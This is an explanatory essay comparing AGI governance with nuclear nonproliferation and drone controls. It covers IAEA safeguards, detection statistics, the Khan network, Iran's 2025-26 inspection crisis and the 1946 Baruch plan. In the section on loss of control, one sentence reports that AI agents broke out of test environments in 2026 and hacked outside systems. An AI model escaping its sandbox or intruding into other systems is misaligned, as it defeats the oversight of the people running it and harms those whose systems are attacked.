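# Artificial general intelligence compared with nuclear technology and drones: disruption and control

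## The question, the three technologies and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Politicians, engineers and scholars often compare it with earlier technologies that had both civilian and military uses, mainly nuclear fission and sometimes drones. A popular argument is that AGI should be manageable because governments responded to earlier fears with treaties, inspections and export rules, and civilisation survived. People had expected nuclear weapons to spread to dozens of countries and lead to a general war, and later they worried about the spread of armed drones.

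Klyman and Piliero (2024) state the nuclear premise boldly in *AI and the A-bomb*, writing that the world, having invented the means to destroy itself, "managed to prevent the use and spread of the world's deadliest weapons". That is too strong, since the United States used two such weapons in 1945 and nine states now have them, though the spread did stop well short of what many feared. Even so, Klyman and Piliero think today's policymakers can hope for only a fraction of that success with AI.

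The argument mixes three questions. How disruptive was each technology? Did controls limit the harm, or was it something else, such as deterrence, expense, lack of interest or luck? And does AGI share the features that made the controls work where they worked? If luck limited the harm, copying the treaties will not help much. If the treaties worked because bomb material is scarce and hard to make, someone still has to find an equivalent for AI.

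### What counts as AGI

According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. A group of AI researchers coined it again a few years later when they needed a title for a book. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it.

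Definitions have multiplied since. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a person can. The researcher François Chollet would measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require a machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they check this with the batteries of tests that psychologists give to people. The systems they tested in 2025 did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that those systems did very well on knowledge but badly on storing long-term memories, and that under this definition a system must match people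 across the full range of abilities.

Each wording has its critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general, and that Hassabis's version leaves out physical skills such as walking. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously from one another and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine.

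The dispute became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that one Google executive dates AGI to the language models of several years ago, while a veteran of the field thinks that a machine that needs the whole internet to learn does not yet qualify.

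This looseness makes AGI harder to control. A nuclear test is a distinct event, and distant instruments can detect its tremor. No comparable event marks the arrival of AGI, so a treaty limiting it would need some measurable stand-in. Writers on international security mostly share a rough core definition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the editors describe that core as performance at or above the human level, over a general range of tasks, with a degree of autonomy.

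### Dual use, general purpose and proliferation

Nuclear fission, drones and AI are all dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Control depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between these uses and that AI lacks them. A power station can run without anyone making bomb-grade material, whereas the same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

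In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of nuclear diplomacy, disputes the nuclear half of that contrast. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line between civilian and military uses lay, and that long political, legal and technical negotiation produced that line. This seems right, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Still, the negotiators could base the line on something physical, and it is less clear what that would be for AI.

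A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and improves many other technologies. AI is a general-purpose technology, but nuclear fission is not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases much of its case on this difference. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian firms use a technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that deep integration makes inspections hard for states to accept, because an inspector who examines a state's AI also sees its military and economic secrets.

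Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more states or groups. The nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, export rules and political pressure that states use to counter the spread of nuclear weapons. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation* describes the bargain. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, with no timetable. The other signatories promised not to acquire the weapons, and the treaty provided for cooperation on peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs the safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring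 and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

AI can proliferate by simpler means than nuclear technology. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases them.

### The three technologies

Fission splits heavy atomic nuclei, releasing energy and neutrons that split more nuclei. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction a weapon needs. A reactor holds the reaction steady and turns the heat into electricity, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in about a millionth of a second. Both uses stem from the discovery of fission in 1938, and the bomb came first, in 1945. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations.

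Drones are aircraft with no crew on board, and the word covers two different kinds. Large armed drones, such as the American Reaper, cost millions of dollars, take off from runways and carry missiles over long distances. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary export-control arrangement of 1987, covers large drones as well as missiles. Small drones come from the consumer electronics trade, and a soldier can attach an explosive to one that costs a few hundred dollars. In Ukraine, operators steer some of them through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) includes a photograph of a field covered in used cable.

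AI developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, whose computing power is called compute. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. As of December 2026, the leading models carry out long tasks with little supervision. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI has also put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. According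 to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if its user accepts a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes if the user wants 80 per cent, and an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost 62,000 dollars in four months.

### Four senses of disruption

People who call a technology disruptive may mean any of four things. The most obvious is mass harm, where an attack or accident kills or injures very many people. The bombs of August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people in two cities. Drones also kill many people, but usually a few at a time. The usual worry about AI is that a model will help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that AI had caused no mass deaths.

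A technology can also shift military power, which can matter even without any fighting. Nuclear weapons made it close to suicidal for one nuclear state to invade another. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would undo this, because no state could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender has decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons. He worries more about individuals and small groups who could build weapons of mass destruction with AGI's help. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders who merely believe a rival is about to gain such a capability may attack to prevent it.

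The third sense of disruption is economic upheaval, for which nuclear power and drones offer limited comparisons. They changed particular industries, whereas AGI could by definition do most cognitive work. Keep The Future Human predicts, at the least, much higher income inequality and a concentration of power in a few hands. The evidence so far is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below expectation.

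Loss of human control, finally, means that people can no longer direct or stop a system, and it is mainly a worry about AI. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked into outside systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders take this possibility seriously enough to want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up.

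It is useful to distinguish between mass harm, military power, effects on work and loss of control, because a given control may address only some of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, concerns the spread of nuclear weapons and does not address employment. People who credit governance with containing nuclear technology usually mean that it has limited mass harm and, to some extent, military power. Claiming that governance could also limit AGI's effects on work, or prevent loss of control, requires a further argument.

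### Who draws the comparison, and for what

People with opposite aims compare AI to nuclear technology, some of them to warn of its dangers. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* criticises this comparison as too simple and proposes nuclear winter as the closer parallel.

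Others want to model AI governance on an existing institution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, and Hassabis and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have pointed to the same agency. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

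Others use the nuclear analogy to argue for faster AI development. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to race to advanced AI. A few months later, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Because people can use the analogy to argue for both an inspectorate and a race, it does not settle much by itself.

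*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for preferring the nuclear precedent: the stakes are comparable, the Cold War left the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify, and people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. The third is a reason to expect the analogy to persuade people, not a reason to think it accurate.

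People who reject the nuclear comparison often offer reassurance. Bhide (2024), in *AI more gradual and diffuse than sudden and transformational*, likens AI to telephones and vaccines, which developed slowly through the work of many people. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, however, argues that agriculture and industrialisation were normal technologies in this sense and hurt a great many people before they helped.

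Drones come up less often. Dumbacher compares AGI with both nuclear fission and autonomous weapons, and groups technologies by whether they do physical damage directly. Those that do, such as fission and chemical weapons, have in some cases come under binding treaties. Information technologies, in which Dumbacher includes AGI, have had informal arrangements at best. Autonomous weapons don't entirely fit this pattern, because they do direct damage but the only control Dumbacher lists for them is a political declaration.

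### What an analogy can and cannot establish

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and engage with an actual nuclear case or theory. It excludes works that made no recommendations or only proposed that existing treaties cover AI weapons.

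The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development of the technology.** Historians of the 1940s ask whether secrecy worked (Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project) and why the American plan for international control of atomic energy failed.
- **International security.** Strategists adapt ideas such as deterrence. One proposal has rival powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.
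- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress how badly the model fits software.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer and more optimistic group looks to the licensing of reactors, where the operator has to show that risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if nuclear technology and AI are not closely similar. It gives analysts terms for describing exactly how competition in AI differs from an arms race. It also provides warnings, for example that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. Finally, it widens the range of options. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so proposing something on that scale for AI has a precedent.

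The finding warrants some caution because Hatz's criteria admitted only authors who already thought nuclear history had something to teach. But it is plausible, and it does little to support the reassuring argument. Nuclear history can provide a vocabulary or a warning even if bombs and software differ greatly, but it can't show that controls will work on AGI because they worked on the bomb, at least if the differences affect whatever made those controls work.

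Several of the scholars Hatz reviews concede that history offers no counterfactual and that the nuclear age is a sample of one. Nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without the NPT and count the bombs. The absence of nuclear war since then is also weak evidence on its own. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, each year independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would still be about 19 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with good controls, but also with poor controls and a fair amount of luck. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) adds "at least not yet" to its remark that the bomb did not wipe out humanity.

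Drones help a little here, because they spread much further than nuclear weapons did, and comparing the two outcomes gives some evidence about causes. But drones also differ from nuclear weapons in price, destructive power and how much armies wanted them, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The choice of cases is also open to question. Klyman and Piliero mention a Cambridge list of 55 analogies for AI, and would themselves look more closely at cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. With so few cases, it is safer to examine how each control worked, including what inspectors measured, what suppliers refused to sell and what violators stood to lose, and then ask whether AI has any counterpart.

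## How inspectors check that nuclear material is not used for weapons

Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time counting uranium and plutonium. They rarely look for bombs, which a state could hide in an ordinary building, and they don't try to control the basic science, which has been public for decades. They can work this way because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material and few plants can make it. Asterisk describes highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" hope to find a similar ingredient that inspectors could locate and measure.

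A state can make fissile material by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, mostly by spinning uranium gas in large numbers of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it builds up in uranium fuel inside a reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, behind thick shielding because the fuel is dangerously radioactive.

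Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so instruments can identify them and estimate how much there is. Inspectors can even tell how far someone enriched uranium in a room from specks of dust wiped off a surface there.

Plutonium production is easier to monitor than uranium enrichment, because reactors and reprocessing plants are hard to hide, while a centrifuge plant can fit in an underground hall and needs fairly little electricity. Inspectors also have to watch civilian enrichment closely, because making ordinary reactor fuel removes most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach weapons grade. A kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 20 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent (reactor fuel), 1.7 kg at 60 per cent and 1.1 kg at 90 per cent (weapons grade).

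### From a declaration to the Security Council

The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specific items, and the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty voluntarily let the IAEA check selected facilities.

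A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and submits the design of each facility. Inspectors then visit to check that the building matches the design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that states originally had to submit a design no later than about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a later version of the rule, modified Code 3.1, they must submit it as soon as they decide to build.

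Next comes material accounting, which resembles a bank's bookkeeping. For each area of a plant, over a set period, the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors at a plant that handles sealed fuel rods can count the rods and expect the total to match the plant's records. When a plant handles powders, gases or liquids, the amount measured almost never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

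Between visits, inspectors rely largely on seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera above a storage pond records anything that moves. If the seal is intact and the film shows nothing unusual, inspectors can use their last measurement without repeating it. They call this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to restore after a long gap in monitoring.

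Inspectors compare the operator's records with what is in the building. They count items, weigh a random selection and send samples to a laboratory. Once a year, IAEA staff draw a conclusion about each state. If they report a serious problem, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can vote to find the state in non-compliance. The Board must then report the finding to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, as Britain, France, Germany and the United States reminded it in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026). The IAEA cannot punish anyone. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

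### How much, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out a state making a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, takes this definition from the agency's glossary. The unit allows for losses during processing, so it differs from a critical mass.

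The agency also has timeliness goals, meaning how quickly it wants to notice that such an amount has gone.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

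The goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA makes the pessimistic assumption that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has rehearsed the work with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The IAEA may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

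Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at a large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If measurements at a plant of that size had an uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation), the error on the year's balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The balance would be off by more than that in about one year in three, even if nobody had diverted any plutonium.

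An inspector who raised the alarm at 80 kg would therefore accuse many innocent operators. If the agency wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, then by the usual statistics the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 263 kg or nearly 33 significant quantities.

Inspectors can improve on this by balancing the plant's accounts more often. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kg, and a 1 per cent measurement error would be 6.7 kg, a little under one significant quantity. But the same statistical test would still miss most thefts smaller than about 11 kg, and the agency would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 22 kg. A badly calibrated instrument also errs in the same direction every month, so its errors add up over the year, whereas random errors would partly cancel.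 An insider could take a few kilograms a month without the loss exceeding the normal measurement error.

In 2003 Japan reported that it could not account for about 200 kg of plutonium processed at its Tokai reprocessing plant over roughly 25 years. It later attributed most of the gap to radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste. Nobody showed that any had been stolen, but the accounts alone could not have ruled out theft.

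Surveillance and containment can detect removals that material accounting misses, because they don't depend on subtracting one large number from another. A loss of eight kilograms may not show up in the accounts, but somebody still has to carry or pipe the material out of a heavily shielded building with few exits. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors can cover those exits, and at the largest plants inspectors are present whenever the plant runs. These measures work well, but only at buildings the inspectors know about.

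### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of it had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings the regular inspectors did not visit. Their job had been to verify that the declared material was still there, and they had little means of checking whether Iraq had declared everything.

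The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places the state has not listed as nuclear facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples there.

The Protocol improved inspections but did not fully fix them. Acceptance is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline. Asterisk reports that the Protocol is in force in 140 states. A careful, patient cheater would probably succeed, according to Asterisk, because the NPT lets members run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. A state can follow every rule until it is very close to a weapon, and inspectors can only warn of the last step.

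North Korea is the clearest case of good detection followed by weak enforcement. When its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Inspectors took samples, but the chemistry of the plutonium and waste pointed to several rounds of reprocessing. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden two waste sites that might have resolved the discrepancy. When the IAEA asked to see them in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

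After the IAEA found a discrepancy from a few samples, its Board declared North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium plants for eight years, with inspectors on site to confirm it. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, declared its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test, although the world had had more than thirteen years' warning.

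### Controls on suppliers, and how Khan got round them

Inspection works better when fewer states have plants to inspect, so exporters agreed to limit what they sell. The NPT lets members export nuclear material and specialised equipment only if the buyer accepts safeguards, but it does not list the equipment. A group of suppliers led by a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, began drafting a list in 1971 and published it in 1974. It is known as the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

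India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could use civilian imports to make a nuclear explosive. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France even though it had not joined the NPT. The group asked members to show particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, it added controls on dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Its rules are voluntary, and political pressure can weaken them. In 2008, for example, the members exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

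The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got past both sets of controls. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the parts suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought from European firms, some of which knew roughly what the parts were for and some of which did not ask. It often bought separate components or half-finished metal that were not on the export lists.

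From the late 1980s Khan and middlemen sold the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They used trading companies in Dubai to hide the real customer and had parts made in countries with weak export laws. A factory in Malaysia, for example, made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya. Each order could look like routine engineering work, so a licensing officer who saw only one had little reason to object.

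American and British intelligence services penetrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television early in 2004. The Security Council then required all states, including those outside the suppliers' groups, to control such exports.

Asterisk says the nonproliferation system held up surprisingly well against Khan. That is fair for Libya, which never got a plant running, but it overstates the system's success with his other customers, since Iran built its enrichment programme on Khan's designs. Supplier controls made the work slower and more expensive and forced buyers to hide, which gave intelligence services something to find. They could not stop a determined state with good contacts and plenty of time. Whether the treaty itself changed many governments'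 minds is a separate question.

### Iran before and after June 2025

Just before the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium and much less about the rest of its programme. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). No other NPT member without nuclear weapons had produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

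Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had also shut inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or rule out a secret plant. Iran and the IAEA were also in a long dispute over four places where Iran had once carried out undeclared nuclear work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, an IAEA assessment in May 2025 gave clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations but found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

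On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, and promised to explain them later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it.

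Inspectors regained some access for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day the IAEA Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped again. From then until early June, inspectors reached only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power station.

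The IAEA has tried to monitor events using commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably still there, but images of the entrance can't show how many containers are inside. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material.

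As of late November 2026, the bombed sites remained closed to inspectors. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Bushehr was the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, but by then it had gone seventeen months without checking the stock.

The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be working. They also ended the inspectors' count of Iran's nuclear material, which had been accurate to within a few kilograms. It is hard to say whether the strikes did more good than harm, even for nonproliferation alone, because inspectors cannot get in to measure what Iran has left.

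Diplomatic enforcement has moved slowly. In the joint statement published by the UK government, the four Western powers told the Board that it had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council after June 2025, to give Iran time to change course. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Security Council action, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers unlikely for that reason. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed a series of sanctions, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Pressure has sometimes made things worse. After a critical Board resolution in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

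At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replies that inspection has become dangerous. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and would learn what inspectors found, and Iran says it has no solid guarantee that the information would not guide further attacks. That fear is understandable because two states have bombed Iran's declared sites, but the safeguards agreement gives Iran no right to suspend it, and the IAEA insists that it remains in force. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Talks on such an agreement were deadlocked in November.

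## Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In March 1963, when only four did, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so this was partly a warning about what would happen without agreements. In an overwhelming majority of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, experts treated further proliferation as inevitable, according to a survey cited in Asterisk.

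Kennedy's numbers came from a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973. China tested one in 1964 and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built several bombs and later took them apart. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built any. McNamara also expected many more states to follow as the weapons' cost fell, perhaps by a factor of two to five.

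The forecasters mostly went wrong by assuming that any state able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. According to Asterisk, about two dozen states today have some nuclear latency, meaning they have much of the technology and skill for a bomb but have not made one. Kennedy's range was about right as a forecast of how many states would be able to build nuclear weapons.

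### The states that stopped

Nobody has an exact count of abandoned programmes, because governments kept them secret and it is often unclear when a study became a programme. According to Asterisk, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards. Longer lists, which include governments that only looked into the idea, name about thirty. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, so by the longer count roughly twenty considered building them but never did.

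| State | What it gave up | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research and plans, by 1968 | Cost, opposition at home, expected Western help in a war |
| South Korea | A secret programme, mid-1970s | American threats to withdraw support |
| Taiwan | Secret work, in the 1970s and again in 1988 | American pressure |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, by the early 1990s | Civilian government, mutual inspections |
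| Iraq | A large secret programme, 1991 | Defeat in war, then intrusive inspections |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, from 1989 | Fewer outside threats, the end of apartheid |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet weapons on their soil, by 1996 | Money, security assurances, Russian control of the launch codes |

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat that had worried Pretoria was fading. President F. W. de Klerk, who wanted to end the country's isolation, ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993. Outsiders had imposed embargoes and sanctions for years, but inspectors came in only after the decision had been made, to check that all the material was there.

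Ukraine's case has become an argument for keeping nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders when it agreed to send the weapons on its territory to Russia. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and began a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had working control of the missiles and would have needed years and a lot of money to get it, so keeping them was probably not a real option. Other governments may still conclude that a country that gives up nuclear weapons risks being invaded.

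### The plan of 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious than the NPT. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers this attempt from 1944 to 1951, mainly from the American side because historians have written less about the Soviet side.

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, completed a plan by a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts did not believe that inspection would be enough if governments went on running their own plants. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the uranium and run every activity with a military use. Countries could keep their own power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless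 for bombs. (The experts thought this was possible, but it isn't.)

The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Once the Authority existed, the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

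President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan a good deal. In his version, private companies would do the mining and refining, violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto on atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave anything up.

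Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, thought this last demand unreasonable. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. In his view, the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

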